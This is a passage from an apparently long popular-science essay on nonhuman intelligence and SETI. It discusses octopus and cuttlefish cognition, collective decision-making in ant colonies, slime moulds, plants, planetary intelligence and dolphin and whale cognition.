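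Octopuses avoid or eat their neighbours, so it is odd that they should be good at learning from them. A simpler explanation than copying is that an octopus that sees another seize a white ball becomes more interested in white balls. In the Naples tests, each octopus watched a trained neighbour open a black box and then tried the box alone. The animals that did well on this social learning test also tended to like novelty, which suggests that the test partly measured willingness to approach strange things. Every octopus had watched a neighbour, so we cannot tell from the scores how much watching helped.

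Cuttlefish did well in a test of patience modelled on the 1972 Stanford experiment, which let children eat one marshmallow immediately or wait for two. *Cuttlefish exert self-control in a delay of gratification task* (2021), by Alexandra Schnell and her collaborators, describes the test, which involved six juveniles, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Each cuttlefish faced two chambers, one with food it could have at once and the other with food it preferred but could reach only after a delay. If it approached one chamber, the researchers removed the food from the other. The longest wait ranged from 50 to 130 seconds, depending on the animal, which is comparable to the waits of some apes, parrots and crows. The University of Cambridge's *Cuttlefish show their intelligence by snubbing sub standard snacks* notes that rats, chickens and pigeons find waiting much harder.

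The cuttlefish that waited longest were also the quickest to learn which of two signals meant food, and to relearn after the researchers swapped them. But a correlation among six animals is fragile, and two more cuttlefish refused to take part. In *Cuttlefish show self-control, pass 'marshmallow test'*, Schnell told Live Science that some animals turned away from the immediate food "as if to distract themselves." This description is a good example of de Waal's use of anthropomorphism as a source of ideas, because researchers could test whether cuttlefish that turn away wait longer than those that don't.

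### What cephalopods have failed, and what nobody has tried

Octopuses failed to learn to pull a lever for food, although rats and pigeons learn similar tasks easily. Octopuses tug at everything, so a test of gentle, repeated pulls may not suit them, just as picking up flat strings did not suit gibbons. Some apparent successes are doubtful too. In a reversal test, an animal learns that one of two objects brings food, and researchers then switch which object does, to see how quickly it adjusts. Octopuses were thought to get better at this with practice. But Bublitz, Weinhold and colleagues (2017), in *Reconsideration of Serial Visual Reversal Learning in Octopus*, point out that earlier researchers had trained the animals on the newly correct object after each switch, punished them strongly, or possibly given them unintended cues, as Clever Hans's audiences did.

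According to Schnell and colleagues, there is only weak evidence that cephalopods recognise themselves in mirrors. Three octopus species did not respond to mirrors at all, and common octopuses, cuttlefish and reef squid treated the reflection as a rival. Common octopuses with a mark on their skin explored it with their arms, but they also did this without a mirror and when the mark was invisible, so they had probably felt or smelled it. Mirror tests are poorly suited to solitary animals that recognise each other partly by chemical cues.

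There is no experimental evidence that any cephalopod can tell what another animal sees or knows. Nor has anyone directly tested whether cephalopods have body awareness, meaning a sense of where their own body parts are and how much space they take up. Researchers have tested this in elephants, dogs, mice, snakes and budgerigars, sometimes by checking whether an animal avoids openings too small for its body. Octopuses would be interesting subjects because they can change shape to fit almost any gap.

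The day octopus hunts alongside several species of reef fish. It may understand what its partners intend, but Schnell and colleagues warn that it may only have learned that following certain signals from the fish leads to food. In a 2021 review, *How Intelligent Is a Cephalopod?*, Schnell and other colleagues argued more broadly that claims of planning or causal reasoning in cephalopods often rest on observations of flexible behaviour that simpler processes could explain.

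Success in one cephalopod is also a poor guide to the others. Cuttlefish can remember what they ate, where they ate it and how long ago, and keep this ability into the last weeks of their lives. They also eat less crab by day once they learn that shrimp, which they prefer, will be available at night. Octopuses given a similar memory task seem to rely on the order of events rather than how much time has passed, so treating "cephalopod intelligence" as one thing would have led to the wrong prediction about their memory.

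### Large brains without societies

Biologists have long suspected that social life makes animals intelligent. According to the social brain hypothesis, primates evolved large brains because they had to keep track of allies, rivals and mates in their groups. The evidence is mixed. One study of primates found that eating fruit predicted brain size better than group size did, and among carnivores the link between sociality and brain size may be due entirely to the dog family. A recent meta-analysis did find that more social animals tend to perform better on measures of cognition, but most of the studies were on mammals and birds.

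Basava and colleagues tested the idea on cephalopods. They began with a mathematical model in which brains use a lot of energy but can store knowledge that helps an animal survive and breed. In most versions of the model, animals learn mainly by themselves and can still evolve large brains if their surroundings offer enough food to make learning worthwhile. The researchers called this the "asocial brain hypothesis". It predicts larger brains in rich, complicated habitats and little or no benefit from living with others. They registered the predictions publicly before running their analyses.

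They then read 3,933 papers and collected data on the 79 cephalopod species with usable measurements of adult brains, about a tenth of all living cephalopod species. They estimated how brain volume varied with habitat, depth and sociability, adjusting for body length, shared ancestry and how much scientists had studied each species. Adjusting for ancestry matters because closely related species resemble each other anyway, and counting them as independent cases would exaggerate the evidence.

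Species that live on or near the seafloor had larger brains than those of open water, by about 0.58 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. The 95 percent credible interval, which has a 95 percent probability of containing the true value under the model, ran from 0.08 to 1.07. Species found only in deeper water had smaller brains. Gregarious species had slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, with an estimate of -0.26, but the interval ran from -0.60 to 0.17, so there may be no difference. The result was similar when the analysis left out octopuses and covered only squid, cuttlefish and their relatives.

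The paper's title goes further than its findings, which Basava and colleagues write are not causal. Life on the seafloor may favour large brains, but animals with large brains may also be better able to live there, or some third trait may be linked to both. The researchers did not measure how much food each habitat offered, and used habitat and depth as stand-ins for the richness and complexity of the environment. They measured the brain and optic lobes but not the nerves in the arms, where octopuses have most of their neurons. They had planned to compare behaviour too, but found too little data to draw conclusions, so the study covers brain size but not intelligence.

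The measure of sociability was also crude. The cephalopods classed as gregarious were usually those that swim in schools, which a squid can do without knowing any of its companions. No cephalopod lives in anything like a chimpanzee troop, so the data can't show how a complex society would affect a cephalopod's brain. Eleven species that tolerate neighbours without schooling had somewhat larger brains than the solitary ones, though the interval for the difference just included zero and the group was small and varied.

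The study still weakens the view that intelligence needs a complex society. Solitary octopuses with large brains were already hard to reconcile with that view, and Basava and colleagues now propose a detailed explanation of how such animals could evolve, with data that fit it. The absence of social groups on another world would therefore be a poor reason to rule out intelligent animals there.

Technology may be different. In the same model, a narrow set of conditions leads animals to rely more and more on learning from others, a path the researchers link to human culture and technology. An octopus can't pass much on, because it usually dies before its young could learn from it. A world of octopus-like animals might therefore have plenty of intelligence in the cognitive sense but never produce a radio signal.

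### How alien is an octopus?

Godfrey-Smith's comparison is useful because the octopus has a large, complicated nervous system that evolved separately from ours and has a very different layout. Octopuses solve puzzles, play and remember where they have hunted, but they are short-lived and mostly solitary, and they don't look after their young once the eggs hatch. People who know only vertebrates would probably not expect this combination. If it can occur on our own planet, we can infer little about how an alien lives from the fact that it is intelligent.

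Octopuses are much closer to us than an alien would be. They share our genetic code, their neurons work in much the same way as ours, and our common ancestor probably already had nerve cells. Richter and colleagues note that the vertical lobe, a part of the octopus brain involved in long-term memory, works in some respects like the hippocampus of vertebrates and the mushroom bodies of insects. These similarities may be the result of convergent evolution, or they may be partly inherited from a common ancestor. An alien that had evolved from different chemistry would have no such inheritance.

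Cephalopods also evolved in the same seas as fish, which ate them and competed with them for food. Basava and colleagues cite research attributing many similarities between cephalopods and fish, including some in their brains, to this rivalry. Because vertebrates were part of the environment that shaped octopuses, octopuses are not a second, independent case of the evolution of intelligence. How far evolution would repeat itself without such contact is a separate, harder question.

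The word "intelligent" in Godfrey-Smith's comparison also needs some care. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, object as Hoffmann does to using humans as the yardstick, and add that mental abilities can't be separated from the bodies that use them. They point out that researchers have called crows "feathered apes", but nobody asks whether humans are "bony octopuses". They accept that an octopus's behaviour can be intelligent, as long as nobody assumes that the process behind it resembles a human one.

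Camouflage shows how much judgments of intelligence depend on which abilities people admire. Cephalopods change colour within a fraction of a second, using skin cells that their nervous system controls directly. A male mourning cuttlefish can show male markings to a female on one side of his body and female markings to a rival on the other. The mimic octopus imitates several unappetising animals, and observers have seen it pose as a sea snake only when damselfish attack. We would call a person clever for working out which disguise would deter which attacker.

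Researchers don't know how much thought these displays involve. The mimic octopus may have a built-in response to damselfish, although preliminary evidence suggests that cuttlefish can learn to change some of their skin patterns. *Towards an Integrated Study of Camouflage and Cognition in Cephalopods* (2025) proposes two experiments that would use camouflage to study whether cephalopods understand that hidden objects still exist and whether they intend to deceive predators.

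But the same doubt applies to puzzles. Octopuses pull food out of shells and crevices in the wild, and Dissegna and colleagues suggest that they use the same hunting technique to get a crab out of a jar. Opening the jar may therefore be almost as natural to an octopus as camouflaging itself against a rock. People are probably more impressed by the jar because they open jars themselves.

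## Can an ant colony be intelligent when its ants are not?

An ant colony has no central brain. Its members are separate insects, unlike the arms of an octopus, which can act without its brain but belong to one animal. Yet colonies choose homes and move heavy objects in ways no single ant could. Researchers call this collective cognition, meaning problem-solving by a group through its members' interactions, beyond what one member does alone. If a colony can be intelligent, anyone looking for intelligent life on another world would have to test groups as well as individuals.

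### How rock ants choose a home

Rock ants and their close relatives live in hollow acorns, rotten twigs and cracks in rock. These homes break easily, so colonies often have to move. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how they choose between sites. A scout inspects any cavity she finds, and if it seems suitable, she goes back and leads a single nestmate there, a slow procedure called tandem running. The recruit inspects the site herself and may then fetch others. Ants recruit faster to good sites than to poor ones, so the better site fills up sooner.

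The next step depends on how many ants have reached a site. *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality* (Franks, Stuttard and colleagues, 2015) reports that an ant judges this number by how often she bumps into nestmates there, which takes her about two minutes. Once the number passes a threshold, or quorum, the ants stop leading nestmates to the site and start carrying them, which is three times as fast. The site that reaches its quorum first usually gets the whole colony, including the queen, whom the workers also carry. In harsh conditions the ants use a smaller quorum, which makes the choice faster but somewhat less accurate.

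Franks and his team tested how well this works when a site keeps changing. They collected 30 colonies of 24 to 92 workers from the coast of Dorset, England, and damaged each colony's nest so that it had to move. One new nest was always mediocre. The other alternated between good and poor every few minutes as the researchers added and removed a red filter that made it look dark inside, which the ants prefer. The colonies made a choice in 44 of 60 trials. They chose the changing nest 81 percent of the time when it was good for three-quarters of each cycle, 48 percent when it was good for half, and 33 percent when it was good for a quarter. Only the difference between the highest and lowest figures was statistically reliable, but the pattern suggests that colonies respond to average quality. Franks and colleagues think ants gather in the nest while it is good and drift out while it is poor,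 so the number inside reflects a running average of the nest's quality without any ant having to calculate it.

This system has no leader, but some ants have more influence than others. *The influence of the few* describes a stable "oligarchy" of ants that controls the flow of information in house-hunting colonies. *A Simple Threshold Rule Is Sufficient to Explain Sophisticated Collective Decision-Making* proposes that a colony could choose well even if each ant only accepted any site above some standard and otherwise kept looking. However, *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* reports growing evidence that a single ant can also compare sites directly.

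Colonies do better than lone ants mainly when the choice is hard. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* (Chan, Weinberg and colleagues, 2026) discusses experiments on relatives of the rock ant in which an irrelevant third option, or too many options, misled single ants more than colonies. Colonies were also better at telling apart two sites that differed only slightly, but single ants did better when the difference was obvious. Pooling many rough judgments helps most when each judgment is unreliable. When one ant can easily see the answer, pooling may only lead the colony to copy another ant's early mistake.

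### A colony compared with a brain

Neuroscientists describe some simple decisions in much the same way. When a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is drifting, separate populations of neurons build up activity for each direction, and the monkey chooses a direction when one population's activity passes a threshold. *On Optimal Decision-Making in Ant Colonies* (2014) lists the parallels with house-hunting ants. In both cases the populations influence each other, the first to pass a threshold determines the decision, and the threshold can change to favour speed or accuracy.

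Researchers have found similar parallels outside house-hunting. Gal and Kronauer (2022) found in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies* that colonies evacuate their nest when the ground gets too warm, and that larger colonies tolerate higher temperatures before leaving. Their mathematical model reproduces this if ants excite their neighbours while the colony as a whole dampens activity, a balance also found in neural circuits. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, start with the fact that a neuron can only fire or not fire. If such yes-or-no units have different thresholds, more of them will respond to the better option, and a majority vote will pick it. Colonies of the ant *Myrmica kotokui* appear to choose this way.

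These likenesses are real but fairly abstract. A crowd choosing between two restaurants by going where most people are already sitting would fit a similar description. The likenesses are also imperfect. *On Optimal Decision-Making in Ant Colonies* (2014) recounts an earlier comparison in which the standard rock ant model could not reach the best possible balance of speed and accuracy, although a honeybee model came close. The paper sets out to build an ant model that can reach it.

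A colony's decision system is also much simpler than an ant's own brain. An ant that has wandered far from home can walk almost straight back because she tracks the direction and distance of each stretch of her journey. According to *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects* (2017), even the most complex colony-level circuits known at the time were simple compared with the neural circuits she uses for this. The premise that ants are not intelligent is therefore doubtful. Ants are capable animals, and the colony adds certain abilities to theirs.

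### Carrying a load through a maze

Longhorn crazy ants, which are about three millimetres long, gather in groups to haul food too heavy for any one of them. In *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* (2020), Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues scattered small cubes at random over a board and gave the ants a ring two centimetres wide that smelled of cat food. Single ants could walk between the cubes with little trouble, but the ring often couldn't pass, so the group had to find a way round.

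The ants succeeded if they got the ring across the board, towards their nest, within eight minutes. On an empty board, this took them less than a minute and a half. They could solve mazes in which up to 55 percent of the board was closed to the ring. At about 60 percent, most mazes had no solution.

Gelblum and colleagues compared the ants with a simulated ring that slid towards the nest with some random jiggling. The simulated ring did as well as the ants when there were few cubes, but fell behind when the cubes formed dead ends. While some ants carry the ring, others roam up to about ten centimetres around it, and a newcomer that grabs the ring can briefly steer the whole group towards a way out. When the simulated ring could detect gaps at that distance, it almost matched the ants. The group's advantage seems to come mostly from detecting gaps farther away, and the experiment gives no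 reason to think that the group plans a route.

Sometimes the ants don't need scouts. When a barrier blocks the load, the group starts swinging from side to side, which helps it get past the edge. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* (2021) attributes the swinging to forces between the ants, with no ant sensing the obstacle. Other ants appear to show foresight by clearing gravel-sized beads from the path ahead. According to *Ants engaged in cooperative food transport show anticipatory and nest-oriented clearing*, an ant starts clearing when she meets a fresh scent mark left by a nestmate, and after each bead she has a 25 percent chance of going on to another.

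### Ants against people

Ants and people are among the few animals that carry large objects together, so researchers can compare them directly. Researchers can also give a group and one of its members the same problem, which they can't do with a brain and a single neuron, as Gompper, Stone and colleagues point out in *The 2025 motile active matter roadmap* (2025). In *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (December 2024), Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues had both species move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The load fits through only after an awkward series of turns, and the most obvious first move is wrong.

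According to the Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024), the ants worked alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80. The people worked alone, in groups of six to nine and in a group of 26, on larger versions of the same puzzle. Handles on the load measured how hard each person pulled. The researchers told some human groups not to speak or gesture and had them wear surgical masks and sunglasses, so that they could communicate only through the load, much as the ants did.

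Larger groups of ants did better. According to *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* by Marco Giancotti, a blogger who quotes the paper at length, very few single ants solved the puzzle, small groups solved it about half the time, and large groups always did if they had enough tries. Among people, roughly 60 percent of individuals solved it in fewer than 13 attempts, compared with 17 percent of silent groups and 75 percent of groups that could talk. The lab's own summary, the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans*, is less favorable to the groups that could talk, reporting that they performed about as well as their average member and no better than their best.

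Giancotti's title is misleading, because people did better than ants on average. Only the best ant groups beat the worst human groups. Ofer Feinerman, who leads the lab, told Nautilus that one person solves the puzzle more easily than a large group of ants.

The ants did better in larger groups because a large group is hard to turn. In the researchers' model, an ant that has just taken hold pulls towards the nest for about ten seconds, then pulls whichever way the load is going. With 80 ants, the load keeps its direction for longer, slides along a wall and eventually finds the opening. With seven, it wobbles and goes back into dead ends. Dreyer and colleagues call this persistence a short-term collective memory. In *Memory encoded in the interactions of ants*, the biologist Tomer Czaczkes (2025) finds this discovery more exciting than the human failures. The silent people also followed each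 other's pulling, but they quickly settled on the most obvious move, which is counterproductive in this puzzle.

The experiment tested only one task, which suits the ants. Longhorn crazy ants routinely haul awkward objects home, and their simple rules happen to work well along walls. The people had to solve an unfamiliar puzzle without their main means of cooperating, pen and paper, or time to train. So the experiment can't show that ant groups are cleverer than human groups in general, or that an ant colony would do well at problems that don't involve moving things.

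A newer experiment from Feinerman's lab, reported by Popular Science in August 2026, used mazes of varying difficulty. Ant groups of nearly every size solved the easy mazes, and larger groups did much better on the hard ones. Simulations could solve the easy mazes by something like tilting and shaking the box until the load fell out, but they needed features copied from the ants to solve the hard ones. The researchers still warned against talking of a "hive mind".

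### Do fixed rules rule out intelligence?

Many people would say that none of this is intelligence. A crazy ant applies the same rules to every maze, and it has good rules because colonies with bad ones died out. On this view, natural selection solved the problem long ago, and the colony is well adapted in the way that a grass is well adapted to a dry field. The physics seems to support this. *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size* (2025) reports that a model devised for magnets, which nobody considers intelligent, describes the load-carrying groups very accurately. In the model, each particle tends to line up with its neighbours.

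The usual reply is that neurons follow rules too. A neuron adds up the signals that reach it and either fires or doesn't, and no single neuron understands chess. If nothing made of rule-following parts could be intelligent, people couldn't be either. The magnet comparison is also weaker than it seems, because in 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used similar mathematics to show how a network of simple neurons could store and recall memories.

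The objection has a better version, which concerns the whole and leaves the parts out of it.

That version requires the colony to learn new responses within its own lifetime. A brain can do this because experience changes the connections between its neurons, so a person can learn to solve a puzzle that none of their ancestors met. Crazy ant groups show little sign of such learning while carrying a load, since their collective memory lasts only as long as the load keeps its course. House-hunting ants show more evidence of it. Chan and her team describe experiments in which the available nests differed in only one feature, and the colonies came to rely on that feature more. Much of that learning may happen inside individual ants, but it changes the colony's choices. An ant colony can therefore be intelligent in the cognitive sense, though modestly and over a narrow range of problems.

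### Slime moulds, plants and markets

This reasoning applies beyond ants, and even beyond animals. The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell without neurons that can spread over an area larger than a hand. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and his colleagues let it fill a maze that had food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends until one thick tube joined the two points by the shortest route. The mechanism is simple. Tubes that carry more fluid widen, and the others shrink.

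A soap film stretched between pins also settles into a short network, and few people would call that problem-solving. The case for the slime mould is stronger because it seems to learn. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour made slime moulds cross a bridge coated with quinine or caffeine to reach food. The moulds hesitated at first, but after several days they crossed as fast as on a plain bridge. Those used to quinine still hesitated at caffeine, so they had not simply become sluggish or hungry. Sceptics can point out that getting used to a harmless nuisance is the simplest kind of learning and that chemical changes in one cell could explain it, but chemical changes in cells also explain learning in animals.

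The dispute over plant intelligence is older and angrier. The biologist Anthony Trewavas has argued since the early 2000s that plants are intelligent, meaning that they vary their growth and development adaptively during their lives. Roots grow towards nutrients, and a Venus flytrap usually closes only if something touches its trigger hairs twice within about 20 seconds, which keeps it from closing at every raindrop. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and her colleagues reported that potted mimosas, whose leaves fold when disturbed, stopped folding them after being dropped a short distance many times, and still did not fold them when dropped a month later.

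Thirty-six plant scientists published a letter in 2007 attacking the new field of "plant neurobiology". They saw no evidence that plants have neurons, synapses or a brain, and thought the field rested on superficial analogies. Trewavas replied that metaphors are useful in science. Much of this argument is about words, but some is factual. In 2016 Gagliano's team reported that pea seedlings had learned to associate a breeze with light, and grew towards the breeze when the light was off. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment in 2020 with more plants and found no such learning, although Gagliano's team replied that the conditions had been different.

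Neither Trewavas's definition of intelligence nor his critics' works well for alien life. His is so broad that it would include skin, which thickens where a tool rubs it. His critics are right that plants lack neurons, but requiring neurons would exclude some aliens before anyone had tested them. People are also reluctant to see minds in things that move slowly, as plants do. The evidence for plant learning is weaker than its defenders suggest, and the failed replication counts against the most ambitious claim.

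Markets raise the opposite problem, because their parts are already intelligent. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek described how, when tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people all over the world use less of it, although hardly any of them know why. A market therefore processes information that no trader has. But it has no purpose beyond those of its traders, and it can inflate a bubble that many of them recognise as foolish. The silent groups in the T-puzzle were likewise less capable than the people in them.

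### Planetary intelligence

In 2022 the astrophysicist Adam Frank, the planetary scientist David Grinspoon and the physicist Sara Walker extended the idea to whole planets. They define planetary intelligence as acquiring and using collective knowledge on a planetary scale, in a way that becomes part of how the planet's systems work. They criticize the Drake equation for treating intelligence as a trait of individual members of a species, when it might also belong to groups or to the biosphere, all life on a planet.

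Their argument starts with microbes, which sense their surroundings, signal to each other, store information and take part in feedbacks that help to regulate the oxygen in the air. On a lifeless planet, a change in oxygen is only chemistry, but on a living one organisms respond to it, so Frank, Grinspoon and Walker suggest that it carries meaning. They list five properties that an intelligent planet should have, including networks of meaningful information and the ability to maintain itself.

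By this standard, today's Earth does worse than Earth before humans. Human technology spans the planet but disrupts the climate and other systems it depends on, so the planet has become less able to maintain itself. Their example of planetary intelligence beginning to form is the international effort to save the ozone layer. They think civilisations that reach a stable relationship with their planets will last longer, so astronomers are most likely to detect them.

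That last point is useful whether or not a planet can be intelligent. The rest is hard to test, and Frank and his co-authors describe some of their examples as highly speculative. Ant colonies compete and reproduce, so natural selection can improve their rules. Critics of the related Gaia hypothesis, which holds that life keeps Earth habitable, object that selection has no obvious way to do the same for a planet. Frank's team cites newer work suggesting that selection could favour stabilising feedbacks. Even if it does, a planet may stay habitable the way a thermostat keeps a room warm, without being intelligent.

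### When the concept admits too much

A wide concept can still be useful if it leaves something out. Requiring a system to learn within its lifetime would exclude soap films, thermostats and probably most plant behaviour. It would include people, octopuses, some ant colonies and perhaps slime moulds. It would also include the human immune system, which develops responses to new germs and keeps those responses for decades, though hardly anyone calls it intelligent. Definitions based on achieving goals would include even more systems.

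Calling both individuals and groups "intelligent" causes the most trouble when we try to predict what they will do. If a crow solves a puzzle, we can reasonably guess that it will explore others, but if a group of crazy ants moves a T-shaped load through a maze, we can predict little except that it will do well with other loads. We can't know from the word alone which guess to make. It would help to say what kind of problem the system solves, whether it learns, and whether the solver is an individual or a group. The last point matters because a researcher who gave the T-shaped load only to single ants would have recorded almost nothing but failures.

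The idea of planetary intelligence comes closest to making the word "intelligence" meaningless. If every long-established biosphere has some intelligence, then fi, the fraction of living worlds on which intelligence emerges, is close to 1. Astronomers would then need another word to distinguish a planet with radio telescopes from one covered in microbes.

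## What do whales and dolphins show about intelligence without technology?

Dolphin research was linked to SETI from the start. The ten scientists at the 1961 Green Bank meeting, for which Drake wrote his equation, called themselves the Order of the Dolphin. *Origins of SETI*, a study of the meeting also titled *The Order of the Dolphin*, traces the name to one of the ten, the neurophysiologist John Lilly, who was trying to talk with dolphins. According to Nautilus' *Dolphins Are Helping Us Hunt for Aliens*, Lilly thought that people who couldn't communicate with animals so closely related to them were unlikely to recognise signals from space.

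Lilly confidently forecast that humans would communicate with another species "within the next decade or two" (Shiga, *Of Other Networks*), but he did not succeed. In the 1960s he gave some of his dolphins LSD, and he lost his funding before the decade ended. Denise Herzing, a marine biologist who has studied dolphin communication for more than 40 years, says unfounded claims from that period halted research on the subject for a long time (*AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new*, Science News, 2025).

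Whales and dolphins, together called cetaceans, test SETI's ideas better than almost any other animal. A bottlenose dolphin's brain weighs about 1.6 kilograms, slightly more than a human's, and a sperm whale's weighs about 8 kilograms, more than any other animal's. Many cetaceans live for decades, look after their young for years and learn from each other, whereas octopuses share only the large brain. But cetaceans have no hands, and nobody can light a fire or smelt metal under water. However clever they are, they cannot build a radio, so they don't meet SETI's definition of intelligence.

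### Sentences for dolphins

Lilly had hoped to decode the dolphins' own sounds. The psychologist Louis Herman instead invented two small languages and taught them to two young female bottlenose dolphins in Honolulu. Phoenix learned words made of computer-generated sounds played underwater, and Akeakamai learned words that a trainer signalled with arms and hands. The words stood for objects, actions and modifiers, and the researchers could combine them into hundreds of commands of two to five words, according to the abstract of the 1984 paper by Herman, Douglas Richards and James Wolz, reproduced in X-Ray Mag's *Dolphins comprehend sentences*.

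The dolphins had to pay attention to word order. In Akeakamai's language the destination came first, so "person ball fetch" meant "take the ball to the person." Phoenix's language put the action in the middle. In one test Akeakamai got 23 of 24 sentences right, and both dolphins did only slightly worse with new commands than with familiar ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Dolphins Are Getting the Word From Trainers*.

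A dolphin might follow such commands without understanding that a gesture stands for an object. *What Laboratory Research has Told Us about Dolphin Cognition* (Herman, 2010) describes a test of this. Akeakamai learned a gesture that turned an object's name into a question about whether the object was in her tank. She answered by pressing one paddle for yes and another for no. With one object in the tank, she was right on 92 percent of the 36 trials in which the researchers asked about that object and 94 percent of the 18 in which they asked about a missing one. With three objects, she was right on 72 and 78 percent, respectively, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

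The researchers also gave the dolphins commands that made no sense. When a trainer told Akeakamai to carry the tank's window to a surfboard, she usually stayed where she was and stared at the trainer. Sometimes she took something movable to the surfboard instead, but she never tried to move the window. Another command, "person ball hoop fetch", broke the grammar by naming three objects in a row. She typically picked out a legal command within it, such as "person hoop fetch", and carried that out.

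Gisiner and Schusterman, in *Combinatorial Relationships Learned by a Language-Trained Sea Lion*, studied a similar skill in an animal much less known for its intelligence. Ronald Schusterman and his colleagues had taught sea lions a gestural language modelled on Herman's, and the sea lions also obeyed combinations of signs they had never seen. Schusterman thought they had learned rules linking signs to objects and actions, and he saw no need to describe the combinations as sentences. Herman disagreed. The sea lions may be cleverer than people had assumed, but their success also suggests that the task does not require an ability special to dolphins.

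Herman's experiments are good evidence that dolphins can learn abstract rules and remember what a symbol refers to. They are much weaker evidence about how dolphins communicate with each other. After years of training, Phoenix and Akeakamai received commands in a language designed by people, about objects people had put in a tank. The experimenters used human language as the standard, and dolphins could be very good at things that nobody has thought to test with a command.

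### Mirrors for animals without hands

In 2001 Diana Reiss and Lori Marino reported that two male bottlenose dolphins at the New York Aquarium had recognised themselves in mirrors. The researchers drew on the dolphins with black ink, in places the animals could see only in a reflection. In some control sessions they used a pen filled with water, so that a dolphin felt the touch but had no mark. Both dolphins swam to reflective surfaces and turned the marked parts of their bodies towards the surface, and Reiss and Marino concluded that they were inspecting the marks.

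In the mirror test, a chimpanzee shows that it has noticed a mark on its body by touching it, but a dolphin can't do this, so observers must judge from its posture what it is looking at. Dolphins also twist and turn in front of mirrors when they have no marks. Gordon Gallup, who invented the test, remained unconvinced, and only two dolphins were tested. The result is still interesting because dolphins rely heavily on echolocation, which detects a mirror only as a flat, hard surface.

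Herman's team tested what a dolphin knew about her own body without using a mirror. They taught her gestures for her body parts, and she could then use the part they named, for example to touch an object with her tail. This test is less famous than the mirror test but probably more informative, because the researchers could score each response as right or wrong.

### Traditions without tools, and one with a tool

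Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, tear sponges from the seabed and wear them over their beaks while they probe the sand for fish. The sponge protects their skin from sharp rocks and stinging animals. Daughters mostly learn this from their mothers, and genetic work published in 2005 found that nearly all the sponge carriers belonged to one maternal line. Sponge carrying is one of the few clear cases of tool use by a cetacean.

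Researchers have followed a foraging tradition among humpback whales in the Gulf of Maine almost from its beginning. Humpbacks often blow nets of bubbles around fish. In 1980 observers saw one whale slap the water with its tail before blowing the bubbles. Jenny Allen and her colleagues reported in 2013 that more than a third of the population had been seen doing this by 2007. Whales that spent time with tail-slappers were more likely to take up the habit, and these associations explained its spread much better than shared surroundings alone.

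Male humpbacks also sing, and most males in a population sing the same song at any one time. The song changes gradually, and now and then the whales replace it with one from a neighbouring population. Allen later compared six song types from eastern Australia with the versions that whales around New Caledonia, about 1,200 kilometres away, sang a year later. She told Discover Wildlife that the whales had copied the songs exactly, without simplifying them or leaving anything out (*Humpback whales can teach each other songs, study reveals*). In the University of Queensland's *Whales learn songs from each other in a cultural 'deep dive'* (2022), she says this cultural transmission goes beyond that of any other non-human species.

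The psychologist Eduardo Mercado doesn't believe that humpbacks learn their songs from each other. He thinks that whales alter their songs by processes common to the species, so populations with no contact can arrive at similar songs. He expected this argument to leave other whale researchers "livid or dismissive" (Gambini, 2021). It might explain gradual drift, but it less easily explains why whole songs move eastwards across the Pacific from one population to the next. Researchers have also recorded males partway through switching songs, with themes from the new song spliced into the old one.

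### What are the large brains for?

In 2006 the neuroscientist Paul Manger proposed that cetaceans evolved large brains mainly to keep their brains warm. Water draws heat from a body much faster than air does, and Manger linked the growth of cetacean brains to a cooling of the oceans more than 30 million years ago. Cetacean brains have an unusually high proportion of glia, cells that support neurons, and he suggested that the glia produce heat. The cortex, the outer layer on which human reasoning largely depends, is thin in cetaceans and has sparse neurons and less distinct layers, which Manger took as a sign of limited processing power.

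He also thought people overrated what cetaceans do. He told reporters that a goldfish will jump out of its bowl to reach a bigger space, while dolphins in marine parks don't jump the low barriers between pools. This is a weak argument, because dolphins can clear such barriers, and the elephants that left a tub unused had already shown that an animal may have an ability and not use it.

Marino and 15 colleagues, including Herman and Reiss, replied in 2007 that the fossil record does not support the link with cooling seas, that very large brains normally have a high proportion of glia, and that a cortex laid out differently from a primate's can still be complex. They also cited the behavioural evidence, including the experiments with mirrors and artificial languages. Most of them had spent their careers collecting that evidence, so they knew it well but were hardly neutral judges of it. Manger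 answered in 2013 with a long review that criticised many of the behavioural studies.

Both sides have gained evidence since then. In 2014 another team estimated that the long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, roughly twice as many as a human. In 2017 Kieran Fox, Michael Muthukrishna and Susanne Shultz compared 90 cetacean species and found that those with larger brains tended to have richer social lives and more varied behaviour. In support of Manger's view, a 2021 study from his group compared the brains of three cetacean species with those of 11 of their hoofed relatives and found that a much larger share of the cetaceans' cortical neurons contained a protein that lets cells release energy as heat.

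The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. People use their muscles to lift things, but also to keep warm by shivering. Similarly, if cetacean brains first grew large for warmth, the extra tissue could later have served other purposes, and if they grew large for social life, they would still give off heat. We can't tell how clever the animals are from anatomy, including the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Herman wrote in 1980 that "it is behavior, not structure, that measures the intellectual dimensions" of a species. That seems right, although Manger and Marino also disagree about the behaviour.

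### Counting sounds

Some researchers have tried to avoid this quarrel by measuring the animals' communication with information theory, the mathematics of signals. They can apply its tools to any set of sounds without knowing what the sounds mean. This makes the tools attractive to SETI scientists, who would not know what an alien signal meant either.

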